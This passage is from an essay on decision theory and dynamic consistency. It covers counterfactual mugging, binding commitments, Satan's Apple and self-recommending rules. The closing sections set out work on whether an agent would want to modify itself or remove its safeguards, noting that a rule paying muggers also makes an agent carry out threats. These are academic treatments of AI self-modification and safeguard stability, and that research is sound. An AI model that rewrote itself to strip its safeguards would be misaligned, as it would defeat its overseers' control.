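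As in the glitter case, taking the left box even if it holds a bomb is the better policy in advance. This holds here unless burning to death is worse for the agent than losing $10²⁶. An agent that counted burning to death as a $1 billion loss would have paid less than a trillionth of a cent to avoid the risk. So an agent that follows functional decision theory, the cohesive rule or the great commitment takes the left box and burns to death. Under Gauthier's test, an agent can take the right box, because it would have lost only $100 if it had made no plan.

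MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must imply that you should choose the act with the best result when you know exactly what each act will bring. Here you know that taking one box means death and taking the other means losing $100.

Defenders of the left box compare this to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that it was a bad bet. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gambler has already lost his money, while the agent in Bomb can still avoid the loss. But MacAskill's principle also applies to the traveller in town, who knows that paying will cost him $1,000 and bring him nothing. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has rejected the principle and needs a different reason to take the right box.

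In MacAskill's version, you might be the simulation yourself if the simulated you is conscious and also sees a bomb. If you are someone who would take the left box, the real you would almost never see a bomb, so seeing one is overwhelming evidence that you are simulated, and taking the left box saves the real you $100. If you would take the right box, both the real and the simulated you see a bomb, so you have an even chance of being real, and taking the left box is far too dangerous. Either choice therefore makes sense to the person who expects to make it. Schmied's version avoids this complication by not specifying how the predictor works.

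### Looking only at what is still open

The opposing view is that an agent should use its current beliefs to compare the acts it can still perform. Schwarz holds this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks someone in front of the boxes should ask what would happen if they took each one, whereas under functional decision theory they would instead ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave each answer.

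DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends the view in a case where the later self's choice seems to guarantee a loss. Beauty, an evidential agent, takes part in an experiment. On Sunday, the experimenters toss a fair coin, offer her a first bet, and then put her to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it landed tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and she can't tell the two days apart. Each time she wakes, they offer her a second bet. With one choice of stakes, the results are as follows:

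| Coin | First bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$17 | −$19 | −$2 |
| Tails | −$14 | 2 × $6 = +$12 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. She also knows that after tails she will choose the same way on both days. The second bet therefore seems to be worth −$19 × 1/3 + $12 × 2/3 = $1.67, so she takes that too, and together the bets are certain to lose her $2. On Sunday, when she gave tails a probability of one half, she valued the waking bets at −$3.50 and would have paid up to $3.50 to prevent them.

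DiGiovanni agrees that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she should commit to refusing the second bet. But if she wakes up without having done so, he sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. A pair of bets can be bad even though the second is worth taking given what she believes when she gets the offer. Similarly, he says that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". So an act isn't necessarily a mistake just because it is worse by an earlier prior.

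Some philosophers reject Beauty's reasoning about tails, but DiGiovanni's point about earlier priors doesn't depend on it. He also admits that he can't refute someone who holds, as a basic principle, that choices should be best by some prior. The essay *coherent care* argues against theories that simply update, but it doesn't claim that updateless decision theory is perfect.

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni warns against using verdicts about what to do to support a theory of how to decide. This warning counts equally against rejecting a theory just because its followers burn in Bomb and against Meacham's suggestion that we accept the cohesive rule to the extent that its verdicts seem right. Without such verdicts, though, it is hard to see how to settle a disagreement between someone who starts from the prior and someone who starts from present beliefs.

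DiGiovanni's argument is strongest when the earlier self cared about a possibility that evidence has since ruled out. It doesn't apply to the case of the two copies, because the copy in the blue room exists and goes without its $100.

### Which earlier self?

Someone who defers to an earlier self also has to choose which one. In the comments on DiGiovanni's post, Wei Dai imagined a person who isn't yet sure whether to become updateless, but resolves that if he ever does, he will use the beliefs he has today, not the ones he has by then. When the time comes, he realises that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. He didn't know about it only by accident, and he can now correct that by using the beliefs he had at fifteen. The same reasoning could apply to even earlier selves, so he would need a reason to stop at fifteen.

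The choice matters because earlier selves can disagree. Suppose an agent thought at fifteen that the coin in the mugging had a 95% chance of landing heads, and had learned by twenty that the coin was fair. It would have valued a policy of paying at −$45 when it was fifteen and $450 when it was twenty. After the coin lands heads, it can't do what both earlier selves would have wanted.

DiGiovanni replied that he has no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor who chose between plans might have wanted something else, but he isn't that predecessor, and no predecessor bound him. So if he becomes updateless, he should use the beliefs he has at that moment. Dai answered that this would be obvious for an agent that ran a well-defined decision theory, but people act on philosophical ideas, and nobody yet knows which of them will hold up. Another commenter asked whether we would want our ten-year-old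 selves to have the power to fix our beliefs forever.

Meacham offers three ways to end the regress. The initial beliefs could be the first the agent had, the ones it should have had with no evidence, or the ones an ideal reasoner in its position would have started with. A person's first beliefs are a small child's, so they are a poor guide. The other two options are better stopping points, but the agent may never have held those beliefs. In that case it would be following a standard of good reasoning, which may be sensible, but it wouldn't be loyal to an earlier self.

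### Desires that have gone

Better information can help decide which self to follow when the two differ only in what they know, but not when they want different things. The woman who at thirty wanted to fund a garden could have known every fact she would learn by sixty and still have preferred the garden.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. Years later the desire is gone. Does it still give him a reason to write poems? The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision even partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Most people probably agree with him about the poems. But if we should take account of our future desires, it isn't obvious why our past ones should count for nothing.

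Viganò (2023) argues in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* that each self has a right to pursue its own principles. The earlier self must not close off too many of the later one's options, so a young athlete should also get an education in case she later wants another career. The later self may abandon any plan that conflicts with its new core principles, and would be inauthentic if it continued with such a plan. Viganò compares this with the philosopher Krister Bykvist's view that a past preference counts only if one's present preferences support it.

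She adds that if the two selves share the same core principles, it would make no sense for the later one to drop the plan. But in the mugging, the agent wants money both before and after the toss and still has a reason to drop the plan. Her argument is about changes in what people value, and it gives the woman at sixty a strong case for buying the boat.

Parfit had earlier suggested another reason that commitments can weaken over time. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he treats the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves as a matter of degree. If they are weak enough, we may regard the later self almost as another person, who is less bound by the earlier self's commitments. But he also describes a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, the nobleman signs a document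 that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older man can't release her from it.

Weak connections between the two selves therefore make the earlier self's plans less binding on the later self as plans of its own, but they also make it harder for the later self to waive what others owe the earlier one. Past desires are also a problem for moral theories. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that each of the main positions a utilitarian might take on them creates new problems.

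### Giving past selves a weight

Pettigrew, in a book about how to choose when one's values change, treats a person as something like a group whose members are their selves at different times. The present self decides on behalf of the group. It uses its own beliefs but averages everyone's goals:

$$V(a)=\sum_s P^{a}(s)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(s)$$

Here *P*ᵃ(*s*) is the agent's present probability for the state *s* if it does *a*, *U*ₛ,ᵢ is the utility function it has at time *i* in that state, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight given to that self. Past beliefs get no weight because the present self has already taken their information into account, but this reason doesn't apply to past values.

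One of Pettigrew's examples is Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician but has just lost that desire and now wants to study physics. On the same day, she receives a university place and an invitation to join a band. She owes the university place to her earlier selves, who stayed at home to study while their friends went out. Pettigrew compares her with a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He thinks it would be reasonable for the young woman to give her grandmother's wishes some weight, and for Blandine to do the same for her earlier selves' wishes. He goes further and argues that someone who has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices has an obligation to give that self's preferences some weight, and more weight if the sacrifices were larger.

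Pettigrew adds a condition to stop people from using gifts to gain influence. An act isn't a sacrifice if the person intends to get something back for it. If the grandmother taught the girl so that she would go to university, that was an investment, and it creates no obligation. It was a sacrifice only if she wanted the girl to be free to choose. This has an odd result for the woman with the savings. If she went without holidays in her thirties so that the garden would get the money, her later self owes her nothing. If she did so to leave her later self free to choose, her later self has some obligation to spend the money on the garden. The earlier self's wishes therefore create an obligation mainly when it didn't try to control the outcome. Even without an obligation, Pettigrew thinks a later self may choose to give past values some weight.

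Some apparent changes of goals aren't real. Pettigrew discusses a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suspects that the man's values haven't changed and that fear is keeping him from acting on them, so his present values already count against calling one. If taking 6 now is a temptation of this kind, the time-1 self's own goals favour waiting. But the present-biased agent in the example really values the present more, so any reason for it to wait has to come from something other than its goals at time 1.

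Suppose that agent gives its present goals a weight of 1 and its time-0 goals a weight of *w*. It already plans to wait every time and is considering an edit that would let it take the first 6. The edit would leave the time-1 self better off by 1 and the time-0 self worse off by 2. Its total value is therefore 1 − 2*w*, so it is worth making only if *w* is below 1/2. The red-room copy can do the same calculation. Rewinding its values would cost it $10 and give the original $90 more, so it should rewind them if it gives the original's goals a weight above 1/9.

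These thresholds depend on being able to compare the two selves' utilities. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves the agent's preferences the same. The figures above use a scale on which both selves give a weight of 1/2 to each date after time 1. If we instead chose the scale so that both give time 1 a weight of 1, the time-0 self's numbers would double, its loss from the edit would be 4, and the threshold would fall to 1/4, though neither self's preferences would change. Pettigrew accepts that his method needs a common scale, and it is harder to find one for a musician and a physicist than for two selves who disagree only about dates.

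His method doesn't help the earlier self in the mugging. Both selves want the same thing, and the present self is certain that the coin landed heads, so paying only loses $100, no matter how much weight the earlier goals get.

One could instead give weight to the earlier self's whole verdict, including the beliefs behind it. Pettigrew rejects this because he thinks a group should combine its members' reasons, not the judgements they base on them. But this approach fits many people's reactions to these cases. The table shows how large the weight must be for the agent to keep to the plan if burning to death counts as a loss of $1 billion.

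| Choice | Later self's gain from departing | Earlier self's loss | Weight needed to keep to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver, who is right 90% of the time | $1,000 | $799,100 | 0.0013 |
| One copy paying for the other | $10 | $90 | 0.11 |
| Paying in the mugging | $100 | $450 | 0.22 |
| Waiting for the 10 at time 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Taking the left box in Bomb | about $1 billion | $100 | 10 million |

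An agent with a weight of 1 would pay the driver and the predictor but take the right box in Bomb, which costs its earlier self only $100. The opposing side's objection still applies to this agent, because it knowingly gives weight to estimates that newer evidence has made obsolete.

An agent has less reason to follow its earlier judgment once it has thought of something new. Alice's old plan in Chicken looked better only because she hadn't considered an opponent who always dares, so deferring to her earlier self would mean relying on that oversight. An agent has more reason to defer when its later self is the one likely to be wrong. Someone who decides while sober not to drive home should keep to that decision after four drinks, even if she feels fine, because she was a better judge of the risk when she was sober.

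## Can the earlier self prevent the change, and is its decision theory at fault if it must?

Someone who expects to misjudge her driving after four drinks can give a friend her car keys before the first one. An agent that expects its later self to abandon a plan can similarly bind that self, change how that self will evaluate its choices, or keep information from it. If none of these is possible, the agent can still choose a plan that its later self will carry out.

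### Binding the later self

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that will refuse to pay on heads expects $0, while one that has bound itself to pay expects $450, so binding is worth up to $450 before the toss. If the predictor is right only 80% of the time, paying is worth $350 and refusing $100, so the agent should spend at most $250 on binding itself. An unreliable binding is also worth less, even with a perfect predictor. If a lock on the agent's plan has a 20% chance of breaking, and the predictor can foresee whether it will break, the lock is worth at most 0.8 × $450 = $360.

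Once the coin has landed heads, the agent would pay up to $100 to escape its commitment, so breaking the commitment must cost more than that. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging reports general agreement that an agent should commit itself beforehand if it can. People disagree about what the agent should do if it didn't commit.

Meacham distinguishes binding from willpower. An agent that can bind itself has an extra act available now that leads directly to the outcome of following the plan. An agent with only willpower lacks this act but can carry out whatever it decides. Willpower doesn't help a strict follower of causal or evidential decision theory, because carrying out a plan to pay on heads would mean violating the theory when the time came.

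Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes an agent that follows causal decision theory and is worse off with more control over its later choices. The agent plays a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent may also let a coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice but can't foresee how the coin will land. Before the opaque box is opened, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

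| Plan | If she predicted one box | If she predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet that she was wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Schwarz assumes a form of CDT in which an agent may choose an act only if it still looks best once the agent expects to choose it. If several acts qualify, the agent picks the one with the best prospects. An agent that makes the two choices separately can settle on taking one box, because the other is empty. It then bets that the predictor was right and collects $125.

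An agent that fixes both choices at once can't settle on that plan. If it expects to take one box, it calculates that taking both and betting against the predictor would bring $175. But if it expects to do that, it also expects to find the opaque box empty. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against her, which is worth $75 on average. Being able to bind its later choice leaves the agent $50 worse off, so Schwarz thinks it shouldn't use that ability.

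### Changing how the later self evaluates its options

If the earlier self only constrains its successor, the successor will still want to escape the constraint. The earlier self can avoid this by replacing the successor's decision rule with one that compares whole policies using the earlier self's prior. When the coin lands heads, the successor then pays because its own rule ranks paying highest, and it would spend nothing to escape a constraint that required it to pay.

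A rewrite can also cover many situations at once. Suppose an agent expects twenty muggings, and a separate lock for each costs $50. Locks would leave it with 20 × $450 − $1,000 = $8,000. A single $300 rewrite would leave it with $8,700 and would also apply to muggings the agent hadn't foreseen.

Schwarz discusses this idea as pre-emptive binding, in which people make themselves one-boxers in case they ever meet a predictor. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends it. However, a broad rewrite is risky because the agent has to judge its effects in situations it knows little about. For example, a rule that makes the agent pay muggers will also make it carry out threats even when doing so harms it.

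A causal agent gains nothing by locking or rewriting itself after the prediction has been made. In Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, so even an agent that becomes Son-of-CDT at birth takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An evidential agent takes one box in this version without binding itself. It runs into difficulty when it sees the contents before choosing. Meacham considers an evidential agent born knowing what is in the boxes. It never has a chance to bind itself before learning the contents, so it takes both boxes and is usually poor. But he argues that it has no complaint against its theory, because it never expected to be richer by taking one box. The causal agent, by contrast, agrees that one-boxers generally end up richer.

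### Withholding information and planning around the later self

Some later selves abandon a plan only because of what they learn. An evidential agent facing two transparent boxes takes both, whatever it sees inside, so before looking it expects $11,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. If it were blindfolded, it would take one box and expect $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A causal agent would take both boxes with or without the blindfold.

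It is harder to keep the agent ignorant in the mugging. The predictor asks for money only on heads, so the agent learns from her request how the coin landed. Before the toss, the agent could leave $100 in a sealed envelope for her to collect on heads, but the envelope would then act as a lock, because the later self could no longer choose whether to pay.

An agent can also lose something of value by avoiding information. In the baseball case, the evidential agent would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing whether it will win its bet. If the announcement comes in a broadcast that is worth $2 to the agent for other reasons, it should listen and accept the worse bet.

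An updateless agent has no such reason to avoid information. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argues that it can learn anything, because it will respond to the news as its past self would have wanted, unless somebody punishes it for having learned something. The post's author agrees that updateless agents can learn, but says they still have to decide in advance which information should affect their actions, and may decide badly.

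An agent that can neither bind its successor nor keep it ignorant can at least plan for what the successor will do. Suppose the predictor charges $50 to play. An agent that plans to pay on heads, without considering whether it will actually pay, expects to gain $400 after the fee. It then refuses to pay on heads and gets nothing on tails, so it loses the $50 either way. A far-sighted agent foresees that it would refuse, so it declines to play and keeps its $50.

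Planning of this kind avoids the wasted fee but doesn't recover the $450. One commenter on the post pointed out that a far-sighted agent is dynamically consistent in the usual sense, because it never adopts a plan it will later drop. Wei Dai replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself before the toss if it could. Its later choices match its plans, but it would prefer a different way of choosing.

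### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues from several puzzles, including one called Satan's Apple, that a decision theory is not at fault just because its followers need locks and blindfolds.

In Meacham's version, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each offer takes him half as long as the one before, so he finishes within two minutes. Eve values the whole apple at 1 and each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which she counts as a loss of 10.

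Suppose Eve is certain that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes any other. Refusing this piece won't save her if she is going to take infinitely many of the others, and taking it is harmless if she is going to take only finitely many, so she does better to take it either way. She reasons this way about every piece, takes the whole apple, and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing every piece would have left her at 0.

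A plan doesn't help Eve unless it binds her. If she resolves to stop after a million pieces, she will have the same reason to take the next one. The earlier Eve wouldn't object to that change, since a million and one pieces are slightly better than a million. Each revision is an improvement by her original standards, but infinitely many of them lead to disaster. If there were finitely many pieces and a penalty for taking them all, she would refuse the last one, but in this case there is no last piece to refuse.

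If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first ten pieces and get 1,023/1,024 of the apple. But the binding has to be extremely strong. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that if she has even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, accept that an Eve who can't bind herself is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and knows that his answer won't affect anyone else's, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others should recommend taking theirs for the same reason. Eve is then expelled because the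 advisers can't coordinate, not because any of them reasoned badly.

They conclude that rational agents fare badly in situations like Eve's because they can't bind themselves, and that this inability isn't a failure of rationality. But they say an agent is irrational if it could make a good outcome more likely by forming an intention at the start and doesn't form it.

Meacham draws a general claim, the Binding Principle, from their discussion. On this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Refusing to pay in the mugging therefore wouldn't count against causal or evidential decision theory, because agents following either theory would have secured the $450 if they could have bound themselves.

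The Binding Principle has less welcome consequences for causal theorists. They often answer the objection that evidential agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem by pointing to cases where evidential agents do badly, such as the baseball bets and the transparent boxes. An evidential agent that can bind itself does well in both, so under the principle neither case counts against evidential decision theory. The version of Newcomb's problem with a prediction before birth still counts against causal decision theory, because binding doesn't help the causal agent there.

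The principle does protect CDT from another objection. A man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable prediction says he will go to. Either city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert when night falls in five hours. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns round. Then the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. A causal decision theorist may wander like this for four hours before he heads for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and spend the evening in a tavern, so under the principle the wasted hours are not a fault in his theory.

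### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham objects that giving an agent the power to bind itself changes the decision problem. If Eve can't bind herself, we can't defend her theory by saying that it would have recommended a good choice to someone who could. Omniscience would help her too, but we don't ignore a theory's bad results for agents who aren't omniscient.

Meacham compares the principle with a similar defence of CDT, which says that the man in the desert could toss a coin to decide where to go. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has an even chance of living. But in the original problem he has no such coin and almost no chance of living, so the defence addresses a different problem. Meacham thinks both defences fail for the same reason.

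Meacham accepts that it would be unfair to blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding, but other theories can avoid these disasters without it. His cohesive rule tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act, so it permits Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces even if she hasn't bound herself.

An agent's inability to bind itself is therefore a weak excuse when a rival theory gets a better result with the same options. But a rival that does better in this case may do worse in others. Under Meacham's rule, the alcoholic also goes to the bar, and Meacham counts Eve's expulsion as only one consideration among many in choosing a theory. Satan's Apple may be a minor consideration, because nobody makes infinitely many choices in two minutes, but the mugging and the transparent boxes raise the same question with a single choice.

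### Rules that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so a decision theory can be applied to that choice. Meacham makes this precise by considering strategies that assign an act to every decision problem an agent might face. A decision theory is self-recommending, given certain beliefs and goals, if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the theory ranks best.

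*Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) calls failing this test "a strong strike" against a theory. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail the test, and argues that this counts against them.

Such a failure can arise in a cautious agent. Suppose the agent values a gamble at its worst outcome plus p² times the extra it might win, where p is the chance of winning that extra. Offered a choice between 3 for certain and a fair coin toss for 10 or nothing, it values the toss at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and takes the 3.

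Suppose that a day earlier the agent thinks it equally likely that it will face this choice or simply receive 10. If it would take the 3, its prospects are worth 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.75. If it would toss the coin, it has a 75% chance of 10, worth 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625. So by its own rule, the agent should use a different rule tomorrow.

An expected-value maximiser would toss the coin and would also have planned to. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find that theories which accommodate risk can undermine themselves in this way, while expected utility theory in the style of the statistician Leonard Savage doesn't. But in Savage's framework the probabilities of states don't depend on what the agent does, so it leaves out the predictors who cause trouble for causal and evidential agents.

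Meacham doesn't expect a decision rule to recommend itself in all circumstances. An agent may know that a coin landed heads and also know that it will have forgotten this by the time it can bet. It would do better with a strategy of always betting on heads than with its decision rule, but only because its later beliefs will be faulty. Another agent may care about everyone's happiness now but expect to care only about money in ten years' time. Its rule will favour a strategy of continuing to promote happiness, because the rule ranks strategies by the agent's current goals. The alcoholic's rule ranks going to the bar without drinking above staying at home, but she expects to drink if she goes, so the rule favours staying at home. None of these cases gives the agent a reason to doubt its decision rule.

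Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep their goals and almost never deviate from their rule. Evidential decision theory still fails with the transparent boxes, where it ranks always taking one box far above the strategy its followers carry out. Causal decision theory fails in Satan's Apple. If the agents can also bind themselves, both theories pass, because their followers would bind themselves to the better strategy. But Meacham has rejected the Binding Principle, so he treats the failures as real defects.

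In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author calls a theory stable if it never needs commitments. A reader replied that this sounded question-begging and asked whether instability in that sense was a problem. An agent that refuses on heads can consistently say that it was right to want a lock yesterday and is right to refuse today.

The test also needs restrictions, because if a demon pays a million dollars to anyone who abandons their current decision theory, whatever it is, every sensible theory will recommend its own replacement. Passing the test proves little by itself, since a rule that ranks all strategies equally will never recommend switching to another rule but gives no guidance.

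### Proofs that an agent will leave itself alone

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent provably would not want to rewrite itself, partly so that an AI system with safeguards won't be motivated to remove them. Earlier work studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for that work because it limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities.

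They divide an agent into "agent-moments", each making a single decision. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones, and so don't want to modify them, even when the earlier moments could remove those properties. The name comes from tilings, which repeat one shape across a surface.

Their simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy by its prior. They assume "policy fairness", meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. This excludes the demon who pays agents to change their theory, and anyone who rewards an agent for its programming language.

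Let π be any policy that includes self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective policy, which behaves the same way without any. By policy fairness,

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid \pi)=\mathbb{E}_p\big(u\mid \mathrm{eff}(\pi)\big)$$

So every policy that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative without it, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, an updateless traveller in the desert gains nothing by rewiring himself to pay the driver, because he would pay anyway. But he may be indifferent to the rewiring, so the theorem doesn't rule out harmless edits.

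Demski and colleagues find this proof "not very satisfying" because the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation and never makes a new decision later that its earlier self has to trust. A realistic agent can't work out its response to everything in advance, so it has to trust a later self whose choices it can't yet predict.

They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation separately. Their first theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act it prescribes also looks at least as good when considered separately. Together with policy fairness, this assumption implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and it also rules out the coordination failures that would give a UDT 1.0 agent a reason to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

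In another theorem, the agent needn't know which acts it will choose later, only that it will choose them by UDT 1.0. This comes closer to trust, but the theorem requires strong assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response, and it may not force any further self-modifications. The agent's estimate of the value of its later choice must also be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew that choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

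They expect that future theorems can relax the limit on self-modification but not remove it entirely. If an agent changes itself permanently, it will never have seen all the consequences, so it can't fully learn from experience whether the change was good.

### Stability with a bad prior

The theorem for UDT 1.1 evaluates every policy by the agent's prior, whatever that prior is. An agent with foolish initial beliefs will therefore see no more reason to modify itself than one with sensible beliefs.

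Suppose an updateless agent carelessly gives heads a 95% chance in the mugging and so refuses to pay. If it later thinks more carefully and realizes the coin was always fair, it still refuses as long as it judges by its old prior. An updateful agent with the same careless prior can correct its odds and buy a $50 lock before the next toss. By the corrected odds, it gains $400 a game on average, while the updateless agent gains nothing.

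If the prior had been right, the updateless agent would have gained the full $450 without a lock. So stability is worth $50 a game with a good prior and costs $400 with a bad one. A designer should prefer the updateless agent to the updateful one only if the chance that its prior is right is above 8/9, or about 89%. This threshold falls as locks become more expensive. If the updateful agent can't buy a lock, it gains nothing in either case, and the updateless design is better whenever there is any chance that its prior is right.

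Demski and colleagues note that an agent which hasn't had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs, so a policy chosen using those beliefs will be almost arbitrary too. Open-minded updatelessness deals with this by letting the agent revise its prior. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking much as an updateless agent treats evidence, acting as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage. They haven't yet shown how to build such an agent. An ordinary policy assigns acts to observations, and it is unclear what should count as an observation when the agent has only thought for longer.
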